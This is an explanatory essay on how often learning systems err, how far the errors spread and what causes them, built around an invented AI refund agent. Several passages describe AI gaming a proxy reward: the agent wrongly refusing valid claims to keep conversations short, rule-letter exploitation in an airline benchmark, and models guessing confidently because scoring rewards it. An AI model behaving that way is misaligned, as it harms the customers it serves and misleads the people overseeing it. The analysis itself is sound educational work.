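# Errors in learning systems: how often they occur, how far they spread, and how to detect them

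## What counts as an error in a learning system

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples or trial and error rather than from rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, the models banks use to score loan applications, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are all learning systems. All of them make errors, which can be measured in at least three ways: how often a system errs per decision, how many errors it makes in total, and how much harm each error does. Many people believe that learning systems err more often than humans and do more damage when they err, but this belief conflates the three measures. It also assumes that everyone can agree on what counts as an error, which is easy for a pocket calculator but rather hard for a program that has learned its behaviour.

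### How a system learns

Training starts with a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are random, so its output is useless. Large current models have billions of parameters. The developers run a loop in which the program processes an example, a formula scores the result, and another procedure slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the score. After a very large number of rounds, the output is good enough to use, and in most cases the developers then freeze the parameters.

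In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the score is a *reward*, a number that follows an action and is higher the better the action was by the developers' measure. The training shapes a *policy*, the rule for choosing an action in a given situation. A *language model* first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers usually then train it further, often with a reward based on people's ratings of its answers. United Nations University credits this technique with the success of ChatGPT. An *agent* is a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by searching a database, sending a message or paying out money. It can take many steps, often with nobody checking each one.

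Programmers write the formula for the score and the procedure that adjusts the parameters, but nobody writes the system's goal into the code. Any goal the finished system has is in its parameters, and nobody can yet reliably identify a goal from billions of numbers. Two systems with equal scores in training may behave differently in a situation that training never contained. The mathematician Alan Turing anticipated this division of labour when he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's (Turing, 1950).

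### A shortfall from a named standard

An error is an output or action that falls short of a stated standard. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, says no definition of error is universally accepted, but he thinks most people accept that it involves some kind of deviation. A person can deviate from an upright posture (by stumbling), from what they meant to do, from a suitable route to a goal, or from what is morally right. So a claim that a system made an error is incomplete unless it states what the system deviated from.

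In the imitation game described in Turing's paper, an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. Perfect arithmetic would give the machine away, so Turing would have it give some wrong answers on purpose. Such an answer is an error by the standard of arithmetic, but it helps the machine in the game. Turing added that a mechanical fault would probably show up as a badly chosen wrong answer, which is an error by both standards.

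From here on, we will use the invented example of an online shop where an AI agent decides refund requests. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's rules, and pays or refuses the refund. It decides 20,000 requests a day, while a clerk in the same department decides 80. Under the rules, customers get a full refund on any item that arrives faulty if they report it within 30 days.

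The agent's *intended objective* is what the people responsible for it want it to do, which is to pay every valid claim and refuse the others. The developers cannot check that automatically over thousands of practice cases, so they reward something they can check. Suppose they give one point for each case that closes and does not reopen within a week. That score is the *training objective*. The *learned objective* is the goal, if there is one, that best describes what the trained agent pursues. It may match the intended objective or the training objective, or it may be something that only correlated with the reward during practice, such as keeping conversations short, because cases with short conversations seldom reopened.

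If the agent refuses a valid claim and the customer gives up, the refusal is an error under the intended objective but earns the full point under the training objective. If the agent has learned to keep conversations short, the refusal also succeeds under that learned objective. If the customer comes back the next morning, the refusal fails under the training objective too, but still succeeds under the learned one.

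Whether a model's action counts as an error can depend on the standard used to judge it. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's announcement of one of its language models, describes a scenario from τ2-bench, a test in which the model acts as an airline service agent and has to help a distressed customer. The airline's rules barred flight changes on the cheapest class of ticket but allowed upgrades, so the model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flights, which the rules allowed for the higher class. This fails under an answer key that calls for a refusal. It is correct by the letter of the rules, but an error by their evident purpose. Anthropic presented the episode as a sign that its models had outgrown some of the tests, but an airline that sells cheap tickets on the understanding that they can't be changed might see it as a failure.

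Even a written standard can be wrong. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page kept by researchers at Princeton, lists known faults in the grading or task description of 24 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, the older version of that test. The faults that led to a reduced set of 26 tasks include answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights against the airline's rules, according to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. An agent that obeyed the rules would lose marks on those tasks. Any error rate from the full set therefore combines the agent's errors with those in the answer key, in unknown proportions.

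### Older distinctions

Turing thought that people who claimed machines cannot make mistakes had confused two kinds of error. *Errors of functioning* come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, which by definition never make errors of this kind. *Errors of conclusion* arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output. A machine that is working perfectly but types "0 = 1" has made one. Turing's less contrived example was a machine that draws general conclusions from particular observations, a method he said must sometimes lead to false results.

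That example describes machine learning rather well. A trained system generalises from the cases it has seen, and it can be wrong about the next case even when every circuit works and every line of code does what its programmer meant. Turing had been blunter in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." The remark is a reason to expect an error rate above zero, but it doesn't help estimate that rate, and it applies equally to people.

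In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked which side of a mismatch is at fault. In her example, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Both lists should match what is in the basket. Suppose both have butter on them, but the man bought margarine. The man's mistake is in what he bought, and changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list would hardly correct it. The detective's mistake is in his list, so changing the word there would correct it. Philosophers now call this contrast "direction of fit" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

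Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, thinks the name has misled people because it suggests two mirror images of one relation. On Frost's reading, Anscombe was separating mistakes in judgment, which fall short of truth, from mistakes in performance, which fall short of success. This reading is more useful for a refund agent, because the agent both makes statements ("this parcel arrived on 3 April") and takes actions (refusing to pay), and these go wrong in different ways.

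Anscombe's example requires that the mistake consist solely of the disagreement between list and basket. If the man's wife meant to write "butter" but wrote "margarine", he can follow the list faithfully and still bring home the wrong thing. A training objective that badly expresses what its developers wanted is like her list. A learned objective resembles the detective's list, since observers compile it from what the agent does and nobody gave it to the agent. When the agent's behavior departs from their description, the description may need correcting.

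Psychologists who study human error classify it by how it relates to what the person intended. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents and defined a *slip* as the performance of an action that the person did not intend. For example, he means to stop at the fish store on his way home from the university, but the route is nearly the same as his usual one, so he follows habit and drives straight home. Norman also counts choosing a bad goal or making a bad decision as an error, but not as a slip.

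Reason classifies an error as a *slip* when the actions did not go as planned, or a *lapse* if memory failed. An error is a *mistake* when the actions went as planned but the plan was inadequate to achieve what the person wanted. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who gives the standard dose of an antibiotic to a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need an adjusted dose, has made a mistake. Reason's formal definition of 1990, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course quotes, also excludes failures that can be attributed to chance. *Violations*, which the British workplace safety regulator HSE defines as deliberate deviations from a rule or procedure, are not errors.

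All of this applies to a trained system if the learned objective takes the place of the person's intention. Used broadly, *mistake* then means an error that also fails the system's learned objective, through a false belief, a lack of skill or a slip. *Goal-directed misbehaviour* is conduct that serves the learned objective but that the people responsible do not want. The closest human equivalent is the violation, but the match is loose because a system can pursue an unwanted goal without representing the rule it is breaking. The weak point of the comparison is that a learned objective has to be inferred, whereas a person's intention is usually clear. Mistakes and unwanted goals are therefore often hard to tell apart in practice. Some would object to saying that a system makes mistakes at all. Frost remarks that things without minds, such as rocks and pistons, do not make them. A refund agent's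 errors can be counted without settling whether it has a mind, because the shop supplies the standard. Calling one of those errors a mistake, however, does presuppose that the agent has something like a goal.

### Rate, count and severity

The *error rate* is the number of errors divided by the number of decisions. The *error count* is the number of errors in a given period. If the clerk and the agent both err on 1 per cent of requests, the clerk makes 0.8 errors a day and the agent makes 200. If the agent's rate were halved, a customer's request would be less likely to go wrong with the agent than with the clerk, but the agent would still make 100 errors a day, 125 times the clerk's count. To match the clerk's count, the agent would have to err only once in 25,000 decisions.

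The agent's 200 errors a day don't show that it is unreliable, because a large count may only reflect a large volume of work. Without the agent, the shop would need 250 clerks to handle the same requests, and at an error rate of 1 per cent they would also make 200 errors a day.

*Severity* is the harm that one error does. Reason argues that it depends far more on the circumstances than on the mental process behind the error. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but wrongly operating a control was one of the necessary steps that led to the Chernobyl explosion. Norman describes an experimental text editor in which typing the word "edit" in the wrong mode destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of undoing the damage. Reason complains that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a terrible result came from a huge blunder, when the cause was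 an ordinary absent-minded slip.

Total harm is the error rate times the number of decisions times the average severity, so a system that makes fewer errors can still do more harm. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors a day where the 250 clerks would make 200, but the agent's errors fall on larger orders and cost customers $50 each, compared with $20 for a clerk's. Customers then lose $5,000 a day to the agent, when they would have lost $4,000 to the clerks.

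### One refusal, four causes

A customer receives a broken kettle on 3 April and reports it 20 days later, on 23 April. The shop promises refunds for faults reported within 30 days, but it refuses this one. The refusal could have come about in at least four different ways.

| What happened | Standard that the refusal still meets | What the shop has to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output was "pay", but the link to the payment system failed and the surrounding software recorded a refusal | None | The software around the model |
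| The agent was trying to pay valid claims, read the date 03/04 as 4 March and counted 50 days | None | The date format, or the agent's skill with dates |
| The agent had learned to keep conversations short, and a refusal ended this one | The learned objective | The reward, followed by new training |
| An employee had typed 14 days into the agent's instructions in place of 30 | The written instructions | The instructions |

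Only the broken payment link is an error of functioning in Turing's sense. The misread date begins as what Anscombe calls a mistake in judgment, because the agent's record of the delivery was false and the refusal followed from it correctly. Refusing in order to keep the conversation short is goal-directed misbehaviour. In the case of the 14-day instruction, the agent did what its instructions required, so the fault is in the instructions rather than the agent. Judged by the shop's promise to its customers, however, that refusal is as much an error as the others. Each of the four cases adds one to the error count and costs the customer the price of a kettle.

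## Whether learning faster means erring more

One reason people give for expecting learning systems to err more than humans is that these systems learn so quickly. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system learns by making errors and correcting them.
2. A system that learns faster makes more attempts in the same time, or corrects itself more strongly after each one.
3. Therefore, a system that learns faster makes more errors.

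The argument is appealing largely because "faster" can mean several things. Speed *per example* is how much a system improves with each case it sees. Speed *per hour* is how much it improves in a given time, however many cases it sees. Speed *per correction* is how much a single result changes its behaviour. Engineers call this the step size or learning rate.

AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, learned in little time but needed a great many games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it passed the level of human world champions in days, while champions train for years. The same work lists the very large number of samples that reinforcement learning needs for each new task as an open problem. AlphaZero must have made far more bad moves while learning than any human champion has, because it played so many more games. So the argument is right about errors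 per hour of practice, but those bad moves harmed nobody and are little evidence of how well the finished program plays.

### Learning without many errors

Learning does not always require errors. The clearest example is the halving algorithm, which *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) analyses for learners that must answer every case from the first.

Suppose a new refund agent doesn't know which conditions a claim has to meet. There are ten candidates (the customer has the receipt, the item is in its original box, and so on), and the shop's real rule requires some selection of them. Each condition is either required or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. The agent starts with all of them on a list. For each claim, it applies every rule on the list and goes with the majority result. Someone then tells it the right answer, and it deletes every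 rule that gave the wrong one.

If the agent was wrong, then at least half of the rules on the list were wrong too, and the agent deletes them all. After one mistake at most 512 rules remain, after two at most 256, and after ten only the true rule can be left. The agent therefore makes at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 mistakes, however many claims it handles. A slower learner gets less out of each mistake because it follows one rule until that rule fails, deletes only that rule and moves on to the next. If it's unlucky with the order, it makes 1,023 mistakes.

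The halving algorithm also learns when it is right, because it still deletes the minority of candidate rules that would have decided wrongly. Sometimes it needs almost no mistakes to learn. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of a million order numbers qualifies for a refund, which gives a million candidate rules. The agent can refuse every request until one refusal turns out to be wrong, and then it knows which number qualifies. Littlestone gives a case of this kind, in which the algorithm makes at most one mistake.

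These guarantees hold only if the true rule is on the list at the start and never changes, and the feedback is always correct. They also don't specify when the mistakes will come, because Littlestone lets an adversary choose the order of the cases. The agent might see the same easy claim a million times and then make all ten mistakes in a row. Nobody can keep a list of every rule that a model with billions of parameters might represent. The result refutes the general claim that faster learners must err more, but it doesn't provide an error count for any real language model.

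A learner can also improve by watching someone else, without having to make mistakes itself. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) gave an agent varying numbers of instructional videos, then tested it on questions it had not seen before. The agent's accuracy rose with every additional video in the range tested. A human learner under the same protocol also improved with each video and stayed ahead of the agent, although the human comparison was too small to represent people in general.

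### Where the errors fall

A language model released with frozen parameters made most of the errors it learned from before its release. Littlestone describes a training phase followed by a working phase. Learning occurs only in the first and mistakes count only in the second, so all that matters is the state of the learner when training ends. The refund agent could refuse 100,000 valid claims during training without any customer losing money.

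A frozen model can still learn during a task, because each output depends on the text that came before it. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's models, became much better at learning over time in unfamiliar games when the surrounding software kept its earlier reasoning instead of dropping it between moves. The original test software also discarded the oldest messages, including the model's record of what it had already tried, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

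Errors made in this kind of learning do affect real users, so it is useful to ask how many attempts a deployed model needs in an unfamiliar situation, compared with a person.

### How many attempts AI systems need

Until recently, people made far fewer errors than programs when learning something new. *Language and Experience* (2025) tested people and programs on ten new video games with a limit of ten lives. The median participant solved nine of the ten games. Double DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method that starts with no prior knowledge, solved no levels, and agents that relied purely on a language model never solved more than one level per game. A program built by the researchers solved all ten games, so being a machine did not explain the other programs' failures. Losing a life is an error by the standard of the game, so the players who learned fastest also made the fewest errors.

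*Reason to Play* (2026) counted the steps players took to win each level of a set of games for the first time. People needed 73 on average across the games. The best reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they act, needed a comparable number and solved nearly as many levels in most games. Reinforcement learning programs typically needed 10 to 100 times as many steps on the levels they solved. One of these programs, double DQN, took a median of 23,940 steps in one game.

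The fastest change came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) scores a player by the number of actions it takes to finish each level for the first time. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI system needs 100, the system's score for that level is (10/100)², or 1 per cent. One reason for counting actions is that a player who takes fewer is less exposed to the game's hazards. In the spring of 2026, the best model from a major developer scored 0.50 per cent.

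ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize admits it had expected action counts to keep separating people from AI even on puzzles that both could solve.

I think we should take this result seriously, because the human baseline was demanding. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that 458 members of the public took part, each with one attempt at a game they had never seen. The baseline for a level is the median among those who finished it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. In one of the public games, only 2 of 14 players reached the end.

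These action counts still warrant caution, partly because Astra achieved them with software that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Its best score was 99.9 per cent with that software, but 62.7 per cent with simpler software that keeps only the notes the model writes. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike the work of a refund department. And Astra had already been trained on a huge collection of text, so taking few actions in a new game doesn't mean it learned from few examples overall.

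Smaller projects provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that used a median of 0.77 times as many actions as people on the levels it cleared. But it cleared only 143 of 183 levels, all from the public games, which ARC Prize deliberately made easier and does not use for official scores. Counting only cleared levels also makes an agent look efficient if it fails on the hard ones.

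A system that learns from few attempts can still learn the wrong thing. The agent in *Sensi* (2026) completed its whole learning programme in about 32 actions, compared with a reported 1,600 to 3,000 per game for a rival system, but some of what it learned was false. The paper treats speed as the important result and calls the false beliefs a more tractable problem. That may be right as a research strategy, but the false beliefs matter to anyone who has to use the agent, because it will go on making the errors that follow from them.

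People and AI agents also respond differently to a bad result. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), college students and AI agents played unfamiliar games over several rounds. After a round that went worse than before, people set a new personal best in the next round 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for agents. People's successive rounds were also less alike (an average similarity of 0.54, against 0.66 for agents), which suggests that people changed their strategy more often. The best human had higher top scores than the AI systems tested. An agent that sticks with a reliable but mediocre strategy avoids some errors now but misses a better strategy that would prevent more errors later.

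### When corrections are too large

The argument does better with speed per correction. A simple model shows why, and also where the argument stops working.

Suppose that the shop's software estimates how many days a courier takes to deliver, so that the refund agent can judge claims about missing parcels. Each day the software sees one delivery time, which is the courier's true average plus random noise with variance *r*. It then moves its estimate a fraction *a* of the way towards what it saw:

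new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (observation − old estimate)

With *a* = 1, the software believes whatever it saw last. With *a* = 0, it never learns anything.

Take first a courier whose true average stays fixed. After each update, the software keeps a share (1 − *a*) of its old error and takes on *a* times the new noise. The two are independent, so their variances add. If *V* is the variance of the error, it settles at the value where

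*V* = (1 − *a*)²*V* + *a*²*r*, which gives *V* = *ar*/(2 − *a*).

Large corrections help at the start. With *a* = 0.5, the software removes 99 per cent of a wrong initial guess within 7 observations, whereas with *a* = 0.05 it needs 90. The correct part of the argument is that the fast learner has a larger lasting error, because it keeps adjusting to noise. The variance of that error is 0.333*r*, thirteen times the slow learner's 0.026*r*.

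Even here, the engineer can vary the learning speed over time. If the software sets *a* to 1 for the first observation, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, its estimate is the average of all the observations so far. The error variance after *n* observations is then *r*/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

Couriers change, though. Suppose that the true average also drifts each day by a random amount with variance *q*. We now measure the error as the gap between today's estimate and tomorrow's true average, since tomorrow's decisions will rely on today's estimate. The drift adds *q* to the variance at every step:

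*V* = (1 − *a*)²*V* + *a*²*r* + *q*, which gives *V* = (*a*²*r* + *q*)/(*a*(2 − *a*)).

This splits into a part due to noise, *ar*/(2 − *a*), and a part due to lagging behind the drift, *q*/(*a*(2 − *a*)). The table gives both for *r* = 1 and *q* = 0.01. Because of rounding, the parts don't always add up exactly.

| Fraction *a* | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
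| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.508 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.347 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 1.010 |

Error is lowest at a learning speed of about 0.095. Faster learning means more error only above that speed. Below it, slower learning means more error, and the slowest learner in the table does worse than the one that moves halfway to every new observation. If the system doesn't learn at all (*a* = 0), its error keeps growing. Even if it starts with a perfect estimate, its error variance grows by 0.01 a day and exceeds that of the *a* = 0.5 learner after 35 days.

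Widrow, McCool, Larimore and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter* (1976). Their filter continually adjusts a set of weights to bring its output closer to a desired signal. They called its shortfall from the best possible filter *misadjustment*. One part of misadjustment comes from noise and grows in proportion to the speed of adaptation. When the best weights change over time, another part comes from lag and shrinks as the speed rises. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal. In the table they are equal at *a* = 0.1, which is very close to the exact optimum but differs slightly because the noise and lag in our formula are only roughly proportional to *a* and 1/*a*.

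Widrow (2004), in *On the Statistical Efficiency of LMS Algorithms*, says that almost every modem uses this filter, and that its method is related to backpropagation, the procedure for training neural networks. He also compares it with a more elaborate version that finds the best possible solution from a given amount of data. The simple version can take much longer to learn from a bad starting point. A learner can therefore gain speed by making better use of its data, without making each correction cruder.

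The basic tension between speed and error probably carries over to language models, since their developers also adjust parameters using noisy samples. The numbers from the 1976 analysis don't carry over, because they assume a bowl-shaped error surface with a single lowest point, and we shouldn't expect that of a neural network with billions of parameters.

### Why some trials are unavoidable

In the settings described so far, the learner finds out the right answer after each case, whatever it did. Often, though, it finds out only the result of its own choice. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment doesn't learn how the same patient would have done on another. In such cases a learner has to try options that may turn out to be worse, and Turing's remark that an intelligent machine can't be infallible can be stated precisely.

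Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, considered a long sequence of patients and several treatments of unknown quality. They measured a rule for assigning treatments by its *regret*. If μ* is the average benefit of the best treatment, and *S*ₙ is the total benefit to the first *n* patients, then

regret = *n*μ* − expected value of *S*ₙ.

A rule can have zero regret by luck. If a doctor gives everybody the same treatment and it happens to be the best one, he never errs by this standard. If it isn't, he errs for ever. Lai and Robbins therefore looked at rules that do well whichever treatment is best, in the sense that their regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of *n*. They proved that under such a rule the number of patients on an inferior treatment must grow at least as fast as

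(ln *n*)/*I*,

where *I* measures how much evidence each of those patients provides, on average, that the treatment is not as good as the best one. A rule that tried the treatment less often couldn't tell the real situation apart from one in which that treatment is actually the best, and in that other situation it would do badly.

If one treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and the other 50 per cent, *I* is about 0.0204. Used as an approximation, the formula implies that a good rule gives the worse treatment to roughly 450 of the first 10,000 patients and 680 of the first million. As the number of patients grows a hundredfold, the number given the worse treatment grows by only about half, so their share falls from 4.5 per cent to 0.07 per cent. If the worse treatment cured only 20 per cent, about 40 of the first million patients would receive it. Very bad options are easy to rule out,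 so most trials of inferior options go to those that are nearly as good as the best.

Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that achieve this minimum. Such a rule keeps track of the treatment with the best average so far. It checks the others in turn and tries one only if the highest success rate still plausible for it is at least the leader's average. This rule learns which treatment is best about as fast as possible while treating patients, and in the long run it also puts the fewest patients on the wrong treatment.

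Prior knowledge can lower the minimum further. *Bounded Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (2013) discusses rules that are given the best option's value but not its identity. Their regret can stay below a fixed limit however many decisions they make. The refund agent would be in this position if it had been given the information that the best wording of a message settles 90 per cent of disputes. It could stop experimenting once it had found a wording that did so.

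Whether an exploratory trial counts as an error depends on the standard used to judge it. A patient given the worse treatment did not get the best available care, but the doctor may still have made the best decision possible with what was known at the time.

### Errors that nobody can undo

The theory of regret assumes that a bad trial deprives one patient of a benefit and that the learner then moves on to the next. Much of reinforcement learning rests on a similar assumption, called *ergodicity*, that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so the learner can recover from every mistake.

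In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens without it. They studied agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, which means roughly that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best it can still obtain from where it is. An agent stuck in a trap therefore counts as optimal if its expected reward approaches the most it can get inside the trap.

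Their main theorem makes one assumption about the real environment, that it never offers nearly maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, any event either happens to the agent or becomes inaccessible to it, with probability 1. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its capacity before it could no longer destroy itself.

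The proof relies on possible environments that the agent can never rule out. Suppose the agent has tried a dangerous sequence of actions a hundred times and then gives it up for good. One possible environment looks exactly like the real one so far, but gives maximal rewards forever after the hundred-and-first attempt. An agent that has to do well in every possible environment can't ignore this one, so it has to keep trying the sequence. If each attempt carries at least a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

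One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

One reply is that no company needs its product to be optimal in every computable environment over infinite time. I think this is largely right, and Cohen and colleagues describe a theoretical agent, AIXI, that may stop exploring once the expected benefit is too small. In their example, the agent chooses between an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an untested action that might give 1 for ever. At the start, one test is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the untested action has still given no reward by step 100, another test has an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the agent does better not to test it again. Such an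 agent may miss a better option for ever, but that risk is often worth accepting where errors can be fatal.

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, for example a human. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of handing over falls to zero. The proof applies to an idealised agent, and the safety of exploration still depends on how careful the mentor is.

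### The version of the argument that survives

A learner that needs fewer examples usually makes fewer errors, because it needs fewer attempts to get things right, so faster learning does not in general mean more errors. Making corrections larger increases the lasting error only if they are already above the best size for the amount of noise and drift. A model with frozen parameters has made most of its learning errors before anyone relies on it.

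If each trial carries the same risk of irreversible harm, a system that makes more trials in a day will still do such harm sooner, on average. Suppose that one decision in 100,000 permanently destroys a customer's records, whether a clerk or the refund agent makes it. A clerk making 80 decisions a day would do this about once in 1,250 working days, while the agent, making 20,000 a day, would do it about every five days. The agent errs no more often per decision than the clerk and may well learn more from each loss, but what it learns can't restore the records.

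## Why errors remain after training

A system still makes errors after training ends. Some come from facts that were rare or absent in the training data. Others come from scoring that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, or from cases unlike those in training. Most of the research concerns *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. Researchers judge these systems' answers by whether they are true, so they don't count "I don't know" as an error.

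### Facts too rare to learn

A language model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from text about other people's birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

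Kalai and his co-authors, three of whom work or have worked for OpenAI, proved that such errors follow from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, even if all the text is true. A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature* with the same central inequality.

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Picture a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the source of the training text and half random falsehoods. A language model can sort this pile because it assigns a probability to every possible text. It accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and otherwise rejects it. Then

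rate of false output ≥ 2 × (share of the pile misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid responses. δ is the model's *miscalibration*, the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it accepts and how often those texts occur in the source.

The factor of 2 comes from the way the pile is mixed. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile. If the model accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes it more than twice as often as it appears in the pile. True statements are half as common in the pile as in the source. If the model wrongly rejects some of them and δ is zero, the rejected texts have the same total probability in the model as in the source. The true statements among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| in the model, so the rest falls on falsehoods.

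Suppose users ask a model for birthdays, and it has learned 80 per cent of them. It has no information on the others, so it gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. For each person there are 364 false dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Since 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the model rejects the right date along with the wrong ones for every birthday it hasn't learned. These right dates make up 10 per cent of the pile, so the inequality gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10 − 0.5 = 19.5 per cent. The true figure is 19.9 per cent, because the model guesses on 20 per cent of the birthdays and 364 out of 365 of those guesses are wrong.

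The inequality holds for any language model but is informative only if falsehoods greatly outnumber valid responses and δ is small. A model that always answers "I don't know" produces no falsehoods, which is consistent with the inequality because its δ is large. Training on prediction tends to make δ small, because if a model could predict better by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the texts it accepts, training would push it to do so. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail.

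An estimate Turing devised for random samples can be used to predict how many facts a model will lack. The chance that the next item is new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If a birdwatcher lists 100 birds and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list, the next bird has about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

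This minimum is approximate. The full theorem subtracts δ, a small term for the number of possible answers, and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum therefore rises from 7.7 per cent with a million examples to 18.0 per cent with a hundred million.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations. Hallucinations rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in training. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6 per cent of the training text, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. It also made the model less calibrated, as the inequality implies.

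Some false statements have causes other than rarity. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually get mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest this happens because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Models also have trouble counting letters because they process text in chunks rather than letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

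### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later stages of training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts *L* points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability *c* of being right expects

*c* − *L*(1 − *c*)

points from answering. This is above zero only if *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

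| Penalty for a wrong answer (*L*) | Answering pays above this confidence | Expected score at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a wild guess scores better on average than no answer. With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer at 80 per cent confidence, where its expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, but not at 70 per cent, where it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

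Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so a model that guesses has an advantage.

The same researchers compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, and almost never declined. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini had the higher accuracy but made nearly four times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would score −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8, on a scale where a model that never answers scores 0. When the researchers stated in the question that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped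 declining and answered 21.8 per cent correctly, against 20.2 for o4-mini, so its earlier lower accuracy had come from caution and not from knowing less.

This comparison shows that scoring can hide a model's caution, but not how much of the hallucination in real products comes from scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them empirically.

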